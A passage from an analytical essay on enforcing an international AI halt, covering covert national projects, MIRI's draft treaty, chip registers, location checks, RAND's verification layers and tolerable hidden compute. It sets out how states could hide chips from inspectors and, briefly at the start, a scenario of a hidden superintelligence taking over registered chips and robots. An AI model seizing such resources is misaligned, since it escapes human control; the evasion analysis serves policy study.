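The commenter thinks that a superintelligence in such a world would have few resources. To gain power, it would need robots and more chips, and other governments would see anyone building them. Under Plan A, he argues, a cleverer hidden AI could take over a few percent of the world's huge stock of registered chips and the robots connected to it. The dispute depends on how much a superintelligence could do with few machines. He concedes that his argument fails if it could build weapons in a basement without any industry.

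Hidden chips also wear out, which limits how long a hidden project could use them. At a failure rate of 10% a year, with no factory left to make replacements, 100,000 chips would fall to about 35,000 after ten years and about 12,000 after twenty. A halt is therefore safer if it lasts until the hidden chips have failed.

### How likely is discovery?

Plan A gives a covert project in its scenario less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and moving fast enough to win. The reply under Mowshowitz's survey puts the chance of such a project reaching expert-level AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%. Elsewhere, the Plan A group says that other countries would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100e. The commenter who wants to dismantle the factories thinks spies would have a more than 70% chance of finding a covert project, and that bombing would follow.

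The gap between these figures depends on how long the project takes. If it needs until 2043, it can't win before 2040 even if nobody finds it, so we can infer little about detection from the 10%. If it needs only six or seven years, the 10% implies that spies would find it about nine times in ten. Suppose the chance of discovery is 70% over ten years, with the same risk each year, about 11%. A project that took six and a half years would then have a 46% chance of finishing undiscovered, which is much worse for the other side than the group's 10%.

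Half a million H100e would draw about 350 megawatts before cooling, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. A government could split them among 50 sites of 7 megawatts each. Electricity records would then make the sites hard to tell from ordinary data centres, though training across that many sites would be slower. The project would still need engineers, guards and researchers who knew what the sites were for, and the longer it ran, the more people there would be who could reveal it.

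*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an essay in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important, because cheap technical surveillance will flood analysts with noise and disinformation. But it notes that the tools police use to predict crime could help counterintelligence services predict where foreign officers will meet their agents. China could use such tools to protect a hidden project. The essay does not discuss covert AI projects or give figures that would settle whether spies or counterintelligence services gain more.

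In the AI Futures Project's scenario, reliable lie detectors and better ways of checking data centres also help make both governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. The group gives such lie detectors about a two-thirds chance of being developed in a world that pauses at expert-level AI. They would help only if senior officials agreed to be tested, and they would arrive late in the period when the hidden project could be working.

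A reader of AI Futures Project's blog objects that winning may not be the aim. China could sign the agreement because it slows the United States, run a covert project on the side, and benefit from the slower American pace even if the project failed. This is a good reason to expect attempts, but it does not make them more likely to succeed, and it ignores what China would lose if the Americans found out. The United States would have the same temptation and more chips to hide. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the group admits to "tons of uncertainty" and lists covert projects among the topics it wants people to study.

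The group thinks the agreement is more likely to fail than a covert project is to succeed, and puts the chance that the deal will have collapsed or badly weakened by 2040 at about 50%. Alexander points to the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years, and to the American and Russian arms treaties, which lasted decades before they expired in 2026. After a collapse, a government could switch its registered data centres to AI research within weeks, and its 500,000 hidden H100e would add little to them. The hidden project's remaining benefit would be any algorithm it had discovered and not shared.

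## A worldwide halt that tracks chips: MIRI's draft agreement

Plan A would let companies keep improving their models under a rising ceiling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, wants governments to stop the improvement altogether, and it published a draft treaty in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt until people know how to safely build superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades. They concede that governments don't yet have the political will for it, and call their numbers best guesses.

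### What the agreement would stop

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The main limits are on the total number of operations in a training run, which could not exceed 10²⁴. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to show inspectors their code and data beforehand and use only techniques on an approved list. The article that sets these rules also requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, but the commentary on it mentions only reporting. Runs below 10²² would need no oversight.

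By mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models above this limit, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Since anyone can download many of these models, Scher and colleagues don't try to prevent their use, but they would ban any further training of an existing model that takes more than 10²³ operations. The 10²³ limit applies to each run separately, and no article adds up successive runs on the same model.

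Anyone with AI chips worth more than 16 H100e in one place or one network would have to keep them at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Large data centres could stay where they are. Clusters below about 1,000 H100e would move to larger sites, where their owners could still use them remotely. The article gives countries 120 days to do this, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters.

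Inspectors would also track every new chip from the factory to a declared site, and factories they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. There would be few places to watch, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. The council could limit yearly production, so that a country leaving the agreement would need longer to build up computing power.

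The limit of 16 H100e is based on how long training would take. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The table combines the schedule and training times in the draft's appendix with the earlier estimate of how many copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro a pool could run.

| Cluster | Under monitoring by | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
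|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Day 1 | 3 hours | 55,000 |
| 10,000 H100e | Day 1 | 28 hours | 5,500 |
| 1,000 H100e | Day 10 | 12 days | 550 |
| 100 H100e | Day 100 | 4 months | 55 |
| 16 H100e | Year 2 | 2 years | 9, if the chips have enough memory |
| 1 H100e | Never | 32 years | None |

### Why a finished model changes the problem

Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government that only wants to prevent training can therefore concentrate on large clusters, but one that wants to stop an existing model from doing research has to find every cluster that can hold the model. A cluster of 16 H100s would need two years for a training run at MIRI's limit, but it could start running a downloaded automated researcher the same day.

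Governments also couldn't get back to the easier problem by deleting the model, because they couldn't prove to one another that no copy was left. Barnett concludes that it is far easier never to train such a model. He applies this to any model that could do much of the work of building a dangerous successor, even if the model itself is harmless. He also expects strong pressure to build one, because the danger of automated research is less obvious than the danger of a model that can do damage directly.

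The draft by Scher and colleagues allows inference on existing models because, in August 2025, they thought those models were not obviously good enough at research for their continued use to matter. This assumption is weaker now that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, comes fairly close to the best closed models at improving other models. That doesn't show that it can do research without people, but an agreement signed in 2027 would leave much better research assistants in legal use than one signed in 2025 would have.

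The 16-H100e limit is also loose for inference, because it is based on operations per second and leaves out memory. The 16 H200s on which a user ran Kimi K3 count as exactly 16 H100e, so the agreement wouldn't cover them. About 107 of Nvidia's H20 chips would also stay within the limit, although ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 at serving a model. 16 H100e could run about 57 agents on the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

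Barnett allows for one case in which large clusters would remain the main concern, where a model is dangerous only if it uses more inference on each task than small clusters could provide. This is Ord's argument about heavier inference, and it fails once models that need less inference can do the same work.

### Registers and searches

A chip register is the simplest of the proposed tools, because it needs laws and records but no new technology. Under the draft, each country would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in its covered clusters. Countries would update their lists every 90 days and announce any transfer two weeks ahead. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could repair them in secret.

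Investigators could compare the list with the sales records of chip designers and server makers. But the list would miss smuggled chips without a paper trail, chips in countries that refuse to take part, and, by design, everything at or below 16 H100e. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China, a range that includes Epoch AI's median of 660,000. Barnett would keep the problem from growing by limiting what small buyers can purchase and offering them cloud access instead.

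Other ways of finding chips suit clusters of particular sizes. Satellites can find sites with 10,000 H100e or more from their substations and heat, and inspectors could check that a supposed aluminium smelter with a large power line is one. For clusters of around 100, police would rely on interviews with technicians, payments to owners who hand over their chips, and undercover purchases. MIRI's researchers expect clusters of 10,000 to be relatively easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

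A foreign government has fewer options, since it can't run undercover operations in a rival's territory. It could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each of these inspections unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil. A veto would look suspicious but leave the other side without proof.

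### Location checks

Chips could also report where they are. One proposed method has a server at a known place time a chip's signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Today's chips would need new firmware for this, and Scher and colleagues note that owners could refuse to install it. The update could come bundled with security patches that owners want, but a capable state could probably defeat it anyway. Barnett wants the next generation of chips to work only if they can prove their location.

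The Chip Security Act, which was not yet law in early December 2026, would require weaker tracking of exported chips. It wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States or chips Huawei makes, and presumably wouldn't cover chips exported earlier.

Even a worldwide requirement for location mechanisms would take years to reach most chips. By the earlier projection, if every AI chip sold from the start of 2027 had one, chips without one would still make up as much as a quarter to a third of the world's stock at the end of 2028.

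### Watching the declared data centres

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is being used for. One cheap way to enforce a training ban is to connect the chips with slow cables, since training needs much faster connections than inference. Slow cables wouldn't stop automated researchers, because they work through inference.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines how to check what the chips compute. It draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six largely independent "layers" of verification. Each is meant to check that work is declared accurately and allowed, that declared data centres do nothing else, and that there are no hidden ones. A cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks, so excellent monitoring of declared sites is of little use if hidden ones are easy to build.

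| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Chips it can't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips run only approved system software and keep a record of their work | Early versions exist, but attackers could probably break them | Chips without secure features |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Needs more research | Chips at sites without taps |
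| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices check that the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs more research | Chips at undeclared sites, and small jobs within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start soon | Chips that a few loyal people run |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Could start soon | Chips whose operators lie well |
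| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Already in use | Sites too small to attract attention |

The first layer builds on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced related features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of them in a trial with Anthropic. One problem is that a government would have to trust that its rival's chips contained no hidden flaws. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip controls able to withstand a state's covert attempts to defeat them would take two to five years to develop.

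Network taps could be added to existing data centres, which is their main advantage over new chips. Nobody has worked out how to prove from the recorded traffic that a cluster did only its declared work. The two sides would also need small computing clusters that both trust to analyse the recordings without leaking trade secrets. Until someone solves these problems, MIRI's draft would rely on inspectors and cameras inside the data centres, and would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't check.

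RAND's framework covers the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. A project with 1,000 H100e could fall below that but still run about 550 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. At a parallelisation exponent (λ) of 0.5, each step of its research would take about 41 times as long as OpenAI's. Baker and colleagues think chip security features and network taps might eventually cover smaller uses. Developers could also encrypt a model's weights so that only monitored chips could decrypt them. This might contain a closed model, but it can't help with weights people have already downloaded.

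### Restrictions on research

Monitoring chips limits how much computing goes into training, but better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same amount. The draft would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, faster AI chips, training spread over many small sites, and alternatives to machine learning. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

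Enforcement would focus on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they live and work, and place auditors in some organisations. The draft also suggests paying experts to do other work, as a 1990s programme did for former Soviet nuclear scientists.

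American law has a partial precedent. Since 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons has been secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. No court has settled whether this violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped its main test case, which was against a magazine that wanted to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb.

Small experiments would be the hardest to stop. About half of the past innovations on Barnett's list needed no more than eight H100s, and the draft lets anyone keep 16 unmonitored. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue an alternative to machine learning unnoticed. If AI systems could do the research themselves, tracking human experts would achieve much less.

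### How quickly better algorithms weaken the limits

The most serious technical objection to the agreement is that algorithmic progress will outrun any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, the clusters that inspectors must watch would shrink threefold a year too, and eventually include ordinary computers. A single discovery can also bring a large gain at once. By the same estimate, the transformer alone cut training needs about sevenfold, or about two years' progress at the usual pace. Barnett reports that estimates of the yearly improvement run from threefold to 60-fold.

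Suppose a model able to automate AI research takes 10²⁷ operations to train today. A 1,000-fold improvement in training efficiency would cut that to 10²⁴, which an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100e could perform in two years. The table shows how long the improvement would take, depending on how much the research ban slowed progress. At half the usual pace, for example, a threefold yearly gain would become 1.7-fold.

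| Yearly gain without a ban | Usual pace | Half the pace | A tenth of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 6.3 years | 13 years | 63 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 17 years |

A ban that stopped half of the progress would hold for only a few years at the fast end of the range and for more than a decade at the slow end. If small training runs improve only 1.5-fold a year, as one estimate found, the 1,000-fold improvement would take 17 years even without a ban. But a hidden group could avoid most of this work by starting from an open-weight model.

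Baker and colleagues doubt that governments could maintain a fixed limit on computation indefinitely. They would use verification to track the most advanced AI, so that defenders could prepare before its abilities spread. MIRI's researchers reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may be impossible to defend against, and that defences against others may come too late.

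The agreement allows for lower limits. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change them at once, and the council would have to confirm the change within 30 days. But each reduction would subject more small clusters to inspection, and those are the hardest to find.

### How large a hidden pool would be tolerable?

Defenders of a less ambitious agreement can argue that hidden pools of chips are harmless if they are small enough. At λ = 0.5, an intelligence explosion that took OpenAI one year would take a group with 16 H100 equivalents more than 300 years.

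MIRI argues that a pool's absolute size matters, whatever its share of the world's chips. During a halt the frontier stops moving, so even a slow hidden project could eventually pull ahead. The research production model can give a maximum pool size. In a halt of T years, a project finishes one year of OpenAI's work only if it has at least T^(−1/λ) times OpenAI's computing power. The table applies this to OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e.

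| Length of the halt | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 790 H100e | 17,000 H100e | 170,000 H100e |
| 20 years | 78 H100e | 4,300 H100e | 85,000 H100e |

For a ten-year halt with λ = 0.5, inspectors would need to find projects of 17,000 H100e, which MIRI considers feasible. For a 20-year halt with λ = 0.3, they would need to find projects of fewer than 100 H100e. The calculation assumes that a hidden project has OpenAI's software and chips that never fail, and it ignores the difficulty of training new models on so few chips. These three simplifications probably make its estimate of the tolerable project size too low. But the tolerable size would be smaller if an intelligence explosion took OpenAI less than a year.

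The case for tolerating small clusters is therefore fairly strong for a halt of about ten years, unless extra chips do little to speed up research. It is much weaker for the decades-long halt that MIRI has in mind.

### Whether the intrusion is acceptable

Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose trade secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power. They leave out small-scale computing partly because checking it could mean intruding on consumer hardware. MIRI's draft gives foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites such as military data centres, which would make the agreement easier to sign but would also make it easier for a government to cheat at those sites.

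Scher and colleagues point to similar arrangements in other industries. Two government inspectors work permanently at each American nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without an inspector present. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras. Barnett adds that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive checks of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

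These precedents support inspections of a few hundred or a few thousand large data centres, but they offer much less support for a limit on inference. To stop people from running V4.1 Flash, inspectors would have to reach single servers in universities, hospitals and ordinary companies. For models that fit on one gaming card, they would have to reach roughly 8 million home computers. This would be far more intrusive than a training ban, and inspectors would still miss many of the machines.

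If a state breaks the rules and ignores sanctions, the draft authorises cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The other members would agree not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. These measures might deter a government from building a large secret data centre, but the threat of air strikes is of little use against 16 chips in an office building.
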